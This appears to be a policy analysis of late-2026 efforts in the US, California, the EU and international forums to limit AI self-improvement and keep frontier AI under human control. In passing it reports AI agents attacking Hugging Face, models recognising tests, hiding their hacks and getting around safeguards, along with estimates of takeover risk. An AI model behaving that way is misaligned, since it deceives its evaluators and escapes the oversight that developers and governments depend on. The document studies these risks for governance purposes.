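On 30 September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He guessed about a 50 percent chance that they would automate the whole process by the end of 2028. He expected a lab with automated research to run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the group of about a thousand that had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. People now manage AI agents roughly as they manage employees, but Kokotajlo thought they would become more like a company's board of directors, relying on explanations written by AI systems.

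He also expected misbehaviour to become harder to notice. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide what they have done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests.

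Kokotajlo recommended far more transparency, and complained that OpenAI had given METR only six days on site. He also recommended cutting the share of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research from about half to, for example, 10 percent. The freed compute could serve customers, lower prices and support safety research. This limit would depend on greater transparency, since it couldn't be enforced without records of how labs use their chips.

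Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Chris Painter of METR also testified. According to a viewer's comment on Kokotajlo's published testimony, the chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, thought it critical to clarify when labs are liable for harm. Kokotajlo considered liability necessary but insufficient. A lab may accept the risk of a lawsuit for the chance to build AGI first, and penalties come long after the harm. After a loss of control, there might be no court able to impose them.

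Five days later, all 51 members of the New York City Council held a joint hearing, their first since 2022, on a package of AI bills from Speaker Julie Menin. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that the council, which rarely issues subpoenas, issued them to Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, came voluntarily.

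Coxon said he had spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to "automate" himself. He told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". Coxon left in protest, so he is not a neutral witness, but he saw the work from inside. If he is right, a law that only required human review could change little about how a lab works.

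Turner described objecting, as an employee, to a contract between Google and the Pentagon. He sent DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Google signed the contract while two senior policy executives were still evaluating his proposals. The dispute was about military use of AI, but it is a discouraging example for anyone who hopes staff will enforce a norm against self-improvement.

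OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate it, and the witnesses' estimates were personal judgements. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, and Coxon thought a loss of control more likely than not.

### Bills in Congress

Congress was far from agreement in September. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that House Speaker Mike Johnson favoured a "partnership" with AI companies. OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself.

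Senators also had three competing proposals: a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, a safety bill from Hawley, and a bill from John Kennedy of Louisiana for an AI "kill switch". None had a timetable for a vote, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that 11 AI bills in the House had cleared committee over the summer but had not reached the floor.

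Advocacy groups asked for firmer measures in a letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published on 16 September (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. They wanted binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deployed them "both internally and externally", so a rule on release alone would not have satisfied them.

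Five proposals stood out by early December.

| Proposal | Main limit | Enforcement | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence | A new Cabinet-level Department of AI | Unveiled 23 September |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Ro Khanna) | Ban on self-improving models until safeguards exist and an agency approves | Licences, auditors inside labs, criminal penalties | Planned, 29 September |
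| SAFE AI Act (Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer) | Federal safety standards, with power to limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight | Government evaluators inside labs, civil penalties, power to block models | Discussion draft, early December |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | No release of an advanced model without approval | Licences, with testing by independent organisations | Introduced, early December |
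| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block dangerous models | Testing by independent organisations | Revised version, early December |

Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence itself. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the ban as permanent, whereas most proposals for a halt include conditions for lifting it. Unless the bill also restricted the research leading to superintelligence, a lab could legally let its models improve themselves in a closed loop until they approached the legal definition of superintelligence. By then the loop might be moving too fast for an inspector to intervene.

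A bill from Khanna, a California Democrat, would forbid models that recursively improve themselves and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, which draws on CNBC's account of a summary. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the lab. Khanna based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not on requests from AI executives.

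The new agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and would license training as well as deployment. Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches or logs, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. This would give an engineer a personal reason to refuse an order to bypass a safeguard. But the ban on models that improve themselves shares a weakness with several published red lines, because a lab could argue that its staff were improving the model and only using agents to do it. The final text would need to specify how much human involvement is enough for the ban not to apply.

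*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compared the other three proposals on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could order testing of advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. If that were its only requirement, a lab could still use an unapproved model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would close this gap by having government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

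Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the resources they put into frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

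A regulator could adjust how it used these powers as tests improved or as labs found ways around a fixed rule. But the draft sets no limits itself. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, so an administration that opposed slowing down could leave the powers unused.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the draft bill passed, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill on the first day of its new session, 3 January 2027, these later measures would begin in July 2028, about four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

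The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. The sponsors of all five proposals will therefore have to introduce or reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats are due to control. The SAFE AI Act has some advantage because it is the only one of Transformer's three with sponsors from both parties. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies ought to show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems are widely used. But overriding a presidential veto would take many more Republicans.

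Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft bill. Politico published a leaked copy in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the version of the FRONTIER Act then under discussion. He argued that the draft could even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for speed limits on self-improvement. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have asked legislators for less than Amodei asked for in public. Its response to the SAFE AI Act, which includes the power to set such limits, should help show which explanation is right.

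### Bills in California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already covers some of what a lab does internally. It requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the law's core requirement. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the risks from internal use.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of a few listed behaviours, such as a model evading its developer's control. Self-improvement is not one of them, so a lab could automate its research without meeting the definition unless it foresaw such an incident.

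On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would add self-improvement to SB 53's list of catastrophic risks. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would have to assess and address this risk before using a model internally or releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would check large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, wants independent evaluation "at every step".

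AB 1 would also cover smaller models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, puts the bill's threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of SB 53's. He expects the bill to pass in roughly its present form.

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes further by limiting the pace of research. State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, warned of growth in capabilities that would "blow through our ability to control it", according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). The bill would impose a research compute cap and a waiting period on any developer that has trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay.

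| Date | What SB 27 would introduce |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The compute cap and the waiting period |
| July 2027 | Power for the Office of Emergency Services to limit progress in other ways, or to require a minimum share of compute for safety |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the companies' reports |

The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the wait. A cap of 45 percent would barely affect a lab that now spends half its compute on research, while a cap of 10 percent would force it to move most of that compute to other uses.

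Lifland and colleagues, who support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, think that, optimistically, it might gain about a year for safety research and for negotiating a longer slowdown. But they have many objections, beginning with the exemption for smaller models. They also worry that labs could escape the rules by doing most of their research on smaller models, because only spending on models above $10^{25}$ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold.

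Verification would begin 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state would depend on the companies' monthly reports, which would cover model capabilities, compute allocation and surveys of how much AI helps their staff. The regulator would have no power to audit these reports. This is a serious gap, because a lab could exceed the cap by mislabelling a small share of its compute. Legislators could narrow the gap by giving the embedded evaluators in AB 1 access to the records.

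The penalties might also be too small. California's attorney general could seek a fine for each day of each violation, up to $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. That percentage is also blank. At $1 million a day, breaking one rule for a year would cost a lab $365 million, a modest sum for a company such as Anthropic that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a rate of 0.1 percent would raise the daily maximum to $50 million.

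Lifland and colleagues' other main worry is that the bill would come too late. Kokotajlo, who leads their organisation, thinks there is an even chance that an AI system will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month or so after the limits would start. His colleagues forecast it for later that year. In September, Kokotajlo had told senators that there was an even chance of automating the research process by the end of 2028. Even allowing for differences between the two milestones, such forecasts change too much to determine when a law should take effect, but they are a reason to include powers that the state can use quickly.

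April would be a difficult deadline in any case. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. SB 27 could take effect sooner only if it passed as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's Jason Wolfe supports both AB 1 and SB 27, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will too. The OpenAI employee known as Roon worries about SB 27's caps on the share of compute but supports other parts of the bill. None of the three speaks for their company. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, though he says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

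A third approach is a temporary halt. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill to pause the development of self-improvement technology, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). This is apparently SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also reports plans for a temporary moratorium, along with requirements for human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. A moratorium would avoid arguments about what percentage to set as a cap, but it would need a precise definition of self-improvement as soon as it took effect.

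The bills' prospects are better than they would have been two years ago, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a major AI safety bill. Newsom and his successor, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new AI rules, though that does not commit Becerra to signing SB 27. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring both main bills and has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

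Congress could still override California. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block, for three years after enactment, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek says the draft could conflict with California's proposed requirements. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, and the newer federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. A California law could therefore give the labs a new reason to want federal rules, but mainly if those rules were weaker than California's.

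### What the White House has done

President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such a challenge could delay California's new rules even if Congress did nothing.

Yet his administration has intervened in the release of frontier models. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

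An October article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would formalise the administration's current approach. A law would at least make the criteria public. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, it is hard for a lab to know what it must do or for anyone else to judge whether the government treats labs equally.

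The June episode is good evidence that a government can quickly stop the release of a frontier model using powers it already has. It is much weaker evidence that a government could limit self-improvement, because a lab barred from selling its best model can still use it for research.

The administration has since turned to audits. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That is 21 months before independent verification under SB 27. Auditors could not slow a lab down by themselves, but they could establish how much of its research is done by AI systems and how it divides its compute. Their usefulness will depend on whether they can access internal models and whether they report to the government or only to the lab that hired them.

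Export controls also matter to any future limit that relies on tracking chips. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. If the government cannot trace a large shipment of chips, it will struggle to verify that a rival country has stopped using such chips for AI research.

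### Whether European law reaches inside the lab

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2025, mainly regulates AI that companies sell or put into service in Europe. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's preamble adds that the duties for general-purpose models do not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

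A lab that used an unreleased model to build its successor would probably claim this exemption. A regulator could reply that the work was essential to a product, since the lab intended to sell the successor. The wording allows both readings, so a court might have to choose between them.

The Act requires more of a company once it puts a model on the European market. It presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole European market. The developer must assess and reduce such risks, including those that arise from the model's development. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

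The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more explicit about self-improvement. It lists loss of control among the risks they must assess, and says that AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI could cause it. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

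The code covers some internal use of models that a company also sells in Europe, but it sets no waiting period, compute cap or minimum level of human involvement. The company first decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the Commission can then challenge its reasoning. A lab that never released its research model in Europe could argue that neither the Act nor the code applied to that model, even if the lab had used it to build every product it sold there.

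## What have governments agreed with one another?

California cannot regulate a lab in Beijing, so a limit on self-improvement would eventually need the support of several governments. In the autumn of 2026, governments published two joint statements on frontier models, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling serious AI incidents. None of these agreements restricts the use of AI systems to build better ones.

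### The September call

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The leaders who signed it wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They cited recent cases in which AI systems got around safeguards during tests and broke into real computer systems.

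The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to the expertise needed to evaluate models. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

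The call does not define "deployment". If it means only release, a lab could comply while using an untested model to help build its successor. If it includes internal use, the lab would have to test the model first, but could then run a closed loop with any model that passed.

The capability thresholds are a more promising basis for a limit, because one of them could be the automation of AI research. But the leaders named no thresholds, and the only response they proposed was a meeting. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a pace of one new model generation every four weeks. At that pace, a lab would build two more generations if diplomats took two months to convene.

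The Finnish copy has signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven are European, including Germany, Spain and most of the Nordic and Baltic states. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Most of these countries depend on frontier models built by companies elsewhere, which helps explain why the signatories call for access to AI's benefits as well as for control.

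Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later and listed the powers that had not signed: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Almost every lab able to attempt a closed loop is in one of those six countries.

### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September, France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council to hear from Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Altman told the council, "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, find ways to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse.

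These requests, as AsiaOne reported them, were milder than Amodei's essay of eleven days earlier, which called for limits on the rate of progress. Common standards would be easier for the council to accept than such limits, but the American delegation rejected even common standards if they came with new international bodies. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new structure for global governance.

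China's ambassador, Fu Cong, instead warned against countries forming cliques in technology and forcing others to take sides, and criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to promote open-source models. Chinese companies release much of their work this way. Open release would make a limit on internal use harder to enforce, because a waiting period inside the original lab would not bind anyone else who ran the model.

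Both countries can veto a Security Council resolution, so the council cannot impose a rule on self-improvement that either of them opposes.

### Should testing standards come first?

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the September call but wanted governments to act on self-improvement directly. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), called the proposals for inspectors and an international institution "excellent first steps". He cited the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, who had urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had worked out how to make it safe. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware for verifying a future deal between the United States and China.

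The institute's president had asked for more a few days earlier. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He wanted licences before both development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of companies that fail basic safety requirements. His proposal would stop labs from developing a capability, whereas Brakel's would limit how they use it. Neither statement defines how much automation would count.

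A supporter of the September call could reply that common testing standards have to come first. Governments cannot enforce a threshold that every lab measures differently, and Anthropic has rewritten its own threshold for AI research several times because it was so hard to apply. An early international rule with a bad definition might be worse than no rule, since changing it would require every country's consent.

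That is a good argument against writing a capability threshold into a treaty today, but a weaker one against a rule about conduct, such as a waiting period or a requirement for human approval. Evaluators inside a lab could check whether it had followed such a rule without first agreeing on how to measure the model's intelligence. Governments could also start with a temporary limit and improve the tests while it was in force. If they wait for better tests, they may still be negotiating in March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

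### The Paris declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, in person and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, and four research and civil society groups.

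A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had grown to nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It now had nine companies because the Japanese company Sakana AI no longer appeared, and the Dutch government gave no reason. Three of the six powers missing from the September call had therefore signed a joint text within two months, but the United States, China and India still had not.

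The signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering loss of control as well as misuse, and to publishing non-sensitive findings. They also committed to complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise "across the model lifecycle", with independent evaluation, and to sharing information about serious incidents, including those in which people lose control of AI systems.

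Unlike the September call, the Paris declaration explicitly covers work inside the lab. Developers promised to have mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". These mechanisms would help to stop a closed loop that had gone wrong, if someone noticed in time. But the developers did not say when they would use them, so a lab could run a closed loop without breaking its promise.

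The commitment on standards could do more, because if a national authority required a person to approve each significant change to a frontier model's training, the companies that signed in Paris would already have promised to comply. No authority has set such a standard. The obvious authority to set one for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft is American, and the United States did not sign.

Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds to worry about "systemic risks". Each country's definition of a systemic risk would determine whether these channels protected an employee who reported a breach of a voluntary limit.

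The French version of the declaration, in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, as does the Dutch version, but the Canadian version leaves it out. None of the three versions explains how the signatories would verify anything.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Of the five leading American companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic took part, and both had already endorsed slowing down. Google and Meta did not sign, and xAI is absent from both lists.

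### What the United States and China have agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions but did not sign the declaration. He had been pursuing a narrower arrangement with China. The two governments discussed AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing in May but produced no signed text, according to The Next Web. On 20 September, after talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

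Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. On 26 September, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The details were evidently unfinished, because a week later Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system as something the United States would propose.

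Bessent gave the fullest account on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. Besides the alert channel, he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge.

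An alert channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It would do much less to reveal a race towards self-improvement, because a closed loop that worked as its builders intended would not be an incident. Governments also cannot share what they do not know, and even OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing during the attack on Hugging Face.

Exchanging test methods may be more useful. If American and Chinese evaluators agreed on how to measure a model's ability to do AI research, their governments would have a shared basis for a later limit. But Bessent spoke of tests before release, which could miss models a lab keeps for its own research.

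The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent was more specific, saying the two presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

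Like a norm against the closed loop, this names a kind of decision and requires a person to take part in it. It also extends an understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that two rivals can accept such a principle without trusting each other. But they give up little by accepting it, because few generals want a machine to run a war, whereas a lab that keeps people involved in its research may fall behind. "Involved" is also vague enough to include a person who approves whatever the system recommends.

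At the UN in September, Trump rejected international governance of AI, and he said soon afterwards that he did not want an AI safety deal with China. Bessent said in an interview that the labs had to accept responsibility for the risks. Asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

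The administration tells the labs to slow down by themselves, but it has dismissed their request for an antitrust exemption that would let them do so together. It also opposes the international rules that could assure them that their Chinese rivals were slowing down too.

### China's position

Xi has been more willing than Trump to endorse common rules. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In Shenzhen, he urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders.

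Endorsing human control in general terms does not commit China to a limit on research. Its leaders may also see little reason to accept one while the United States restricts their country's access to advanced AI chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened those restrictions, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in China and exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Like a rule on release, it therefore doesn't cover AI that a lab uses only internally. In 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a non-binding safety framework that comes closer to addressing self-improvement. It warns that AI might one day copy itself and acquire resources on its own, but this describes a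 rogue system rather than a lab's ordinary research.

Two Chinese ministries have also proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export controls, partly to address the risk that AI could escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The proposal would restrict exports, but Chinese labs could keep using the same technologies at home.

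The clearest Chinese support for a rule on self-improvement comes from scientists. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, was among those who backed the 2024 Beijing statement against AI systems improving themselves without human approval and assistance. In his reported remarks in 2026, Xi expressed a similar concern for human control but did not propose such a prohibition.

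### Which parts of a norm exist

| Part of a norm | September call | Paris declaration | US–China contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principle | Human direction, oversight and control | Safe and secure AI, with developers accountable | Human judgement in charge |
| Forbidden act | None | None | Major military action by AI alone, in Bessent's account |
| Work inside the lab | Unclear, since "deployment" is undefined | Safety standards and shutdown mechanisms apply | Not mentioned |
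| Trigger for a response | Capability thresholds, not yet named | No shared threshold | A serious incident |
| Means of checking | Outside evaluators, perhaps an international institution | Outside evaluators, whistleblower channels | Exchange of testing methods |
| Response to a breach | None; states meet when a threshold is crossed | Left to national authorities | None announced |

Governments have agreed more on measures that would support a rule against deploying self-improving AI than on the rule itself. They accept that people should stay in control, that outsiders should test models, and that countries should hear about serious incidents. They have not said what a lab must never do with AI systems in its own research, or what would happen if it did. Their agreement on human control is also weaker evidence of a norm than it looks, because a government can endorse human control while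 expecting its own labs to automate as much research as possible.

The smallest useful addition would be to name automated AI research as the first of the September call's capability thresholds. The evaluators who build the Paris framework could then work out how to measure it, and governments could agree in advance on a response, such as a waiting period. This would build on commitments governments have already made, but would do little unless it bound the countries where the leading labs work.

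At least 24 countries, about an eighth of the UN's members, have signed one or both of the joint statements. The United States and China are not among them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. The G20 works by consensus, so he would need both the United States and China to agree.
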